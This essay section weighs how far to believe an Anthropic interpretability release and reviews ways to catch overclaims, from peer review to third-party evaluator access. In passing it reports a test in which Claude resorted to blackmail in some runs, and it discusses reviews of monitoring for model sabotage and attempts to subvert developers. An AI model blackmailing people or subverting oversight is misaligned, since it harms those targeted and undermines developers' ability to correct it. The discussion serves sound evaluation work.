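Axios passed on the caveat in its second paragraph, writing that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything. It also counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper. Its headline, about Claude's "own space to ponder", is a looser version of Anthropic's language. Other titles went further. Forrest and Caravello's episode of a law firm's podcast is titled *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness*. They put the idea as a question in the episode, but the experiments don't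 show that a workspace is a precondition for anything. The Hugging Face explainer joked a week after the release that "this time the headlines say they found consciousness!"

Anthropic didn't write those titles, and readers who skip a plain disclaimer share the blame. But the company chose to describe the J-space with words such as "mind" and "thoughts", and it told viewers of its video, "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us." People who saw only the video would have missed the disclaimer in the post.

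### How much to believe

The percentages below are rough judgements of how likely each claim is to hold up.

| Claim | Confidence | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models keep some intermediate steps in directions that later computations use | 95% | Swaps worked in three models and passed two good controls | Outsiders with access to Claude finding that other directions work as well |
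| Other large language models do the same | 80% | Nanda's replication was positive overall, but weak on two-step facts | Harder two-step questions on several open models |
| The J-lens finds these steps better than the logit lens in large models | 85% | Nanda accepts the paper's comparison; the one clear failure used GPT-2 | A large open model on which the logit lens wins |
| The J-lens helps auditors think of explanations they would have missed | 75% | Good individual cases, but no false-positive rate | Blind audits that count false alarms and compare simpler tools |
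| Suspecting a test helps to restrain Claude from blackmail | 70% | 13 of 180 against none, with a confound | The same test with unrelated directions removed |
| A clean J-lens reading shows that a model is safe | Under 5% | The researchers themselves reject this | Evidence that harmful plans can't bypass the J-space |
| The J-space is a single system with shared mechanisms | 50% | Suggestive evidence on capacity and connections | An account of what lets a concept in |
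| Claude has a global workspace in the theory's full sense | 10% | No evidence of separate modules | Finding modules that the J-space coordinates |
| Claude has experiences | Little changed by this release | Butlin and his coauthors raise their estimate modestly; Nanda barely moves | Agreement on what would count as evidence |

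## Publishing and review practices that could improve calibration

Checking every claim in a release like the workspace one takes days, and most people who hear about it will never try. Companies, journals and outside evaluators could save readers some of that work by catching overclaims earlier. Some practices test the experiment and others check the paper's wording, but few cover the companion post.

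### Peer review

At a journal or conference, editors choose the reviewers, and authors can't publish there until the editors are satisfied. Unlike the 35 early readers of the Dallas paper, reviewers can therefore insist on a missing control, a comparison with a simpler method or a softer verb. But they seldom rerun experiments and can't do so on a closed model, and nobody sends them the companion post or the video.

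Reviewers also disagree about which papers to accept. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave a tenth of its 2021 submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues reported in 2023 that the committees disagreed about 23 per cent of these papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the review process were repeated. Acceptance is therefore a noisy sign of quality. The experiment doesn't show whether reviewers remove overclaims, since two committees could disagree about a paper's importance and still both ask for more modest claims.

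The evidence on peer review in interpretability is discouraging. Lan and colleagues describe two contradictory accounts of one mechanism that both passed peer review. An audit by Joshi and colleagues, which included conference papers, found that about half of the claims went beyond what the methods supported. Neither source shows what the papers claimed before review, so reviewers may have removed worse overclaims. Comparing submitted drafts with published versions would help show whether they did.

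### Commentary that the company invites

Anthropic chose the outsiders who commented on its workspace paper, and its researchers could revise the paper after reading the comments, as they did after hearing from Dehaene and Naccache. Specialists from other fields are well placed to catch overclaims in the interpretation, because they know how their colleagues will understand a word like "workspace".

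Revision improves the paper, but if the commentators talked the researchers out of a bad claim, readers never see the claim or the objection.

The main weakness of this practice is that the company chooses the commentators, and it can invite people who are friendly to it or whose own theory the result supports. Anthropic did invite Nanda, a researcher from a competitor, and his response included a replication with some failures, which is more than most journal reviewers provide. But the harshest criticism, by Erik Hoel, appeared on his own site, so readers of the release would have had to look for it. A company could reduce this bias by letting someone else choose a few of the commentators and by publishing their first drafts. The evidence that invited commentary works consists of individual cases like this one.

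### Labels of maturity

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, in which Ayonrinde and Lindsey described the J++ lens, carries a notice comparing its contents to results shared at a lab meeting. The notice marks the results as preliminary, so readers know not to quote them as established, and adding it takes the researchers almost no effort.

The notice covers a whole page, though, and the team says that such pages mix early results it expects to develop with minor points it will probably never write up. A reader can't always tell which is which. Each item also has its own link, which takes the reader past the notice. The survey by Barez and colleagues avoids that problem by colour-coding each citation, although the colours show only whether a work was formally published.

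Nobody seems to have measured whether readers take any notice of such labels.

### Code, features and open-model demonstrations

Ayonrinde and Lindsey also released their code, the fitted lenses and an interactive demonstration on an open Qwen model. With materials like these, outsiders can rerun the analysis, add a baseline the researchers left out, and try examples the company didn't choose. Open release is therefore a good way to expose calculation errors, weak comparisons and hand-picked successes.

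There is reasonable evidence that releasing data and code lets outsiders check a company's claims, when someone makes the effort. Using only OpenAI's released data, Chen exposed the weakness of GPT-4's neuron scores in 2026, although the data had been public since 2023. Outsiders also ran Anthropic's workspace code on many open models and mostly failed to find the three clean blocks reported in the paper.

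Outsiders can check less of a company's research when it doesn't release the data and models behind it. Barenholtz had to test Anthropic's claim about emotions on another team's stories because Anthropic hadn't released its own. A demonstration on Qwen, even an open one, can't confirm a claim about Claude.

### Predictions recorded in advance

Researchers who write down what would count as success before running an experiment can't redefine it afterwards. In the strictest version, the registered report, a journal reviews the question and method before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish the paper whatever the result.

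In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

A short calculation shows why 96 per cent is suspicious. If journals published every test, the expected rate would be

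share of positive results = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

where t is the share of hypotheses that are true, power is the chance that a study detects a true effect, and 0.05 is the usual rate of false alarms. Even if every hypothesis were true, a rate of 96 per cent would require a power of 96 per cent, which few psychology studies come near. Many failures must have gone unpublished, or the researchers must have turned them into successes by changing the analysis or the hypothesis.

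Researchers chose the registered format themselves rather than being randomly assigned to it, and 41 of the 71 reports were replications, which people often attempt because they doubt the original. But even among the 30 registered reports of original research, only half had positive results, so replications can't explain most of the gap.

In interpretability, registration would catch selective reporting and success criteria that researchers invent after seeing the results, but not poor measures or verbs that overstate the findings. It also suits only part of the work, since researchers in much of the field look inside a model without knowing what they will find. A team could explore first and register the follow-up. For example, after finding a "rabbit" feature in a few poems, it could commit to testing a fixed set of new poems and reporting how many showed a planned rhyme. The practice is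 much weaker when an outsider does it. Casper listed predictions about Anthropic's SAE paper, but he couldn't commit Anthropic to running any of the tests.

### Shared benchmarks

Researchers can rarely check whether an interpretation is correct, because nobody knows the true mechanism. One solution is to test methods on networks built to have known mechanisms. InterpBench, which Lan and colleagues recommend, consists of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits. A researcher runs a circuit-finding method on them and measures how much of the true circuit it recovers. Lan and colleagues want methods to pass a test of this kind, where one exists, before researchers apply them to a model whose mechanisms are unknown.

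Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. It provides standard tasks, pairs of contrasting inputs and shared metrics, and it keeps some test data private so that nobody can tune a method to it. One part tests whether a method finds the components that matter for a task, and the other tests whether it finds where a model stores a particular intermediate value. Most of MIB's models are ordinary language models whose full circuits are unknown, so its scores generally measure how well a proposed explanation predicts the effects of interventions.

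Benchmarks can catch overclaims about methods. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than the model's raw activations for locating intermediate values. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations and found that most missed over 90 per cent of the known features. But a benchmark can't catch a false claim about what a particular feature does in Claude, and methods that work on small constructed networks may fail on large trained ones. A company can also quote a high score without stating its limits.

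### The proposal for continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues make this proposal because replications and counter-results are scattered. In one of their examples, a researcher retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The result appeared as a comment under a forum post. In another, researchers argued on Twitter about the finding that SAEs give interpretable features even for random networks, and the researchers who reported the finding cleared up misunderstandings there.

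The proposed system has three parts. The first is a website for results that don't fit in a paper, such as failed replications, small corrections and half-finished experiments. Users could comment on a single chart, ask why the researchers chose a measure, or copy someone's abandoned experiment and continue it. Since checking other people's work currently earns little credit, each user would have a public profile listing their reviews, replications and corrections. Reviewers could stay anonymous, and readers could choose to see only comments from verified experts.

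In the second part, users turn experience into guidelines. A user might propose the rule "run the method on a random network too" and link to experiments in which that test exposed a mistake. Others would challenge the rule with their own experiments, and professional auditors could then adopt the rules that held up against these challenges. Lan and colleagues want these rules to be minimal, and they warn against treating them as proof that a study is correct.

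In the third part, software would trace what each claim depends on, down to individual charts and assumptions. If an assumption proved false, the system would lower its estimate for every claim that relied on it and alert the people following those claims. Language models would do most of the tracing, and people would check it. This is the most promising part for calibration, because corrections rarely reach the people who read the original claim.

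Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that reads patients' symptoms and labels urgent cases. The researchers patch some components, see the probability of "urgent" rise, and conclude that these components recognise heart attacks. The auditors collect the code and data, confirm that the altered prompts are realistic, and reproduce the main charts. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent", so they recompute the results with

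logit difference = score for "urgent" − score for "not urgent"

and several of the components turn out not to matter. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Model's output | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| "urgent" | 30% | 36% |
| "not urgent" | 50% | 60% |
| Anything else | 20% | 4% |

The patch raised the probabilities of both "urgent" and "not urgent", and the ratio between them is still 0.6. It made the model more likely to give one of the two labels without changing their relative likelihood. A reader would not find this mistake by comparing the announcement with the paper, since both would accurately report that the probability of "urgent" rose from 30 to 36 per cent.

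Lan and colleagues also built a small auditing tool that uses a language model to check a circuit explanation for seven kinds of evidence. In a toy example, it flagged that the explanation didn't report whether the circuit was stable across random seeds. Because the tool checks only the text, it can detect missing evidence but not false statements, such as an untrue claim that the circuit was stable.

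They answer five objections:

- Practical success is enough, so if a method steers a model well, nobody needs an audit. They reply that someone still has to define "well" and check that the test resembles real use.
- Standards discourage new ideas. They would keep the rules few and drop any that prove arbitrary.
- Some qualities are too hard to define. Auditors could mark such claims as uncertain instead of imposing a threshold.
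- It is too early for standards. They expect poor first drafts, but think the field will be harder to organise once it has grown.
- Techniques change too quickly. They reply that general approaches such as patching and steering will last.

The last reply is only partly convincing. SAEs went from the centre of DeepMind's interpretability work to a much smaller role in about a year, and detailed rules for them could have become outdated just as fast.

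The larger problem is that the website has no users yet, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. They point to established shared guidelines in biology, medicine and software engineering, but they don't measure how much those guidelines reduced errors. The system would also need companies to cooperate, because outsiders can't reproduce an experiment on Claude from a web page.

### The proposal to disclose assumptions

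Lin and Liu, whose audit of ten papers found none with a section on identification assumptions, want conferences to require one. They address their proposal to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the largest machine learning conferences, which already have checklists for authors. A paper would have to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether it claims a cause or only an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim in the abstract.
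3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could show it to be false, an analysis of what happens if it is, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

The fourth requirement is stricter than Lin and Liu's own summary, which asks authors to test only one assumption.

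Lin and Liu apply their rules to a 2023 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The model should answer "Mary", and the researchers used patching to find a circuit for this task. Under the rules, they would have listed three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route the model uses for the task, that patching doesn't open routes the model normally leaves unused, and that their score captures the behaviour. They would also have tested the first two. Lin and Liu complain that Wang and colleagues never dealt with a later paper's warning about unused routes, which is unfair because the warning came a year afterwards. But with a list of assumptions, readers in 2023 would have known what to worry about.

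The proposal targets claims that sound more causal than their evidence supports. It would do little about false results, and it doesn't cover companion posts. A conference also couldn't apply its checklist to a paper that a company publishes only on its own website, though the company could adopt the rules voluntarily.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need rules from causal science. Lin and Liu reply that researchers who hold this view can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal words, which would remove many overclaims. Another objection is that formal rules are premature. Lin and Liu answer that they don't prescribe any theory of causation and ask researchers only to state what their interventions already assume.

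The third objection, that authors will paste in standard paragraphs, is more serious. Lin and Liu suggest guidance for reviewers and provide templates for each method, but templates also make pasting easier. Enforcement might also be hard. In their larger audit, two people using the same rubric often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of only 0.26 out of 1. Lin and Liu take this as proof that current papers are unclear. Reviewers would find a numbered section easier to spot, but they might disagree just as much about whether it was adequate.

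There is no direct evidence yet that disclosure would improve interpretability papers. Lin and Liu borrow the idea from economists, who still argue about causes, but about stated assumptions. In the larger audit, by the stricter of two counting rules, all six SAE papers used a score in place of an argument about causes, but only two of the seven patching papers did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to earlier papers that showed how patching can mislead. If they are right, published criticism can improve a field's wording without any rule requiring it, but the sample is tiny and the coders read only abstracts.

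### Review with access to unpublished material

Conference reviewers see only what a company chooses to submit, but some evaluators now see more. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models, and the company published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR. METR (2026) reviewed part of a later risk report in May 2026 and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text, which is the best sign so far that such a review can alter what a company tells the public.

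In their October 2026 review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree with Anthropic that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

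Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say that its feedback led only to minor changes and did not change their conclusions. The veto still matters when interpreting a series of favourable reviews, because the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

METR's review didn't test Anthropic's interpretability research. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, about matters such as covert capabilities, known misalignment and safeguards. None is specifically about interpretability, though readings of the model's internals could have contributed to the alignment assessment that supports one of them. So METR's agreement that the risk was low is no reason to trust a companion post about Claude's thoughts.

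Two further METR publications, in November, show how private evidence can expose a wording problem. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's sentence was consistent with its estimate, but readers could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

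The difference mattered because Anthropic's early warning threshold depended on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also shows a drawback of this kind of access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers get a better-informed conclusion than they could reach themselves, but they have to take much of it on trust.

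That trust depends on the evaluator's independence. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models during training. This arrangement most directly concerns interpretability, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Goodfire plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that the Goodfire arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI".

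Another assessor, Apollo Research, has terms better suited to catching overclaims. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

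An evaluator also needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test the claim that models haven't attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute it. Anthropic's 2025 claim that transparency allows a check on a model's values is far harder to test, because the company didn't specify the check or its error rate.

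This access would let evaluators run missing controls on the closed model itself, which no other practice allows. For example, they could measure how often an NLA outputs "this is real" when nothing suggests that the model believes it. None of the METR reviews was designed to include such controls.

### A trial of more cautious press releases

The practices so far mostly concern papers and risk reports. The Cardiff team that had linked exaggerated health news to exaggerated press releases later tested whether changing the press releases would help (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, *Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). Nine press offices at universities, journals and funders submitted 312 press releases before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each release to a control group or to one or both of two changes: matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the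 evidence, and adding an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

The press offices were free to reject the suggested changes, and often did. The researchers therefore analysed the results both by the group each release was assigned to and by what the published release said. In each pair of figures, the one for the more cautious releases comes first.

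| Outcome | By assigned group | By published wording |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| News stories that included the statement about cause | 15% against 10% | 20% against 0% |
| Releases with matched claims that received any coverage | 55% against 55% | 58% against 60% |

Only the assigned groups give a fair randomised comparison, and the effects between them were small, partly because press releases in general, including those in the control group, became more cautious during the trial. The differences are much larger when releases are compared by their published wording, but the press offices that accepted the changes may have had studies that were easier to describe accurately. In both analyses, matching claims to the evidence didn't noticeably reduce coverage, which should reassure communications teams that worry they will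 lose readers with careful headlines.

The caveats did less well, with four out of five news stories leaving out the statement about cause even when the release contained it. A company that puts a bold claim in its headline and a disclaimer further down should therefore expect others to repeat the headline without the disclaimer. For a companion post, rewording the main claim would probably help more than adding a paragraph of limitations.

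No comparable trial appears to exist for AI companies, nor any count of overclaims in their posts before and after a change in practice. An interpretability team publishes too few posts to repeat the Cardiff design, but it could randomise readers instead. Half the visitors to the poetry example could read "Claude plans ahead", and the other half could read "Claude planned its rhymes in about half of the poems we investigated". Asking both groups how often the model plans, and comparing their answers, would show how much the shorter sentence had misled people.
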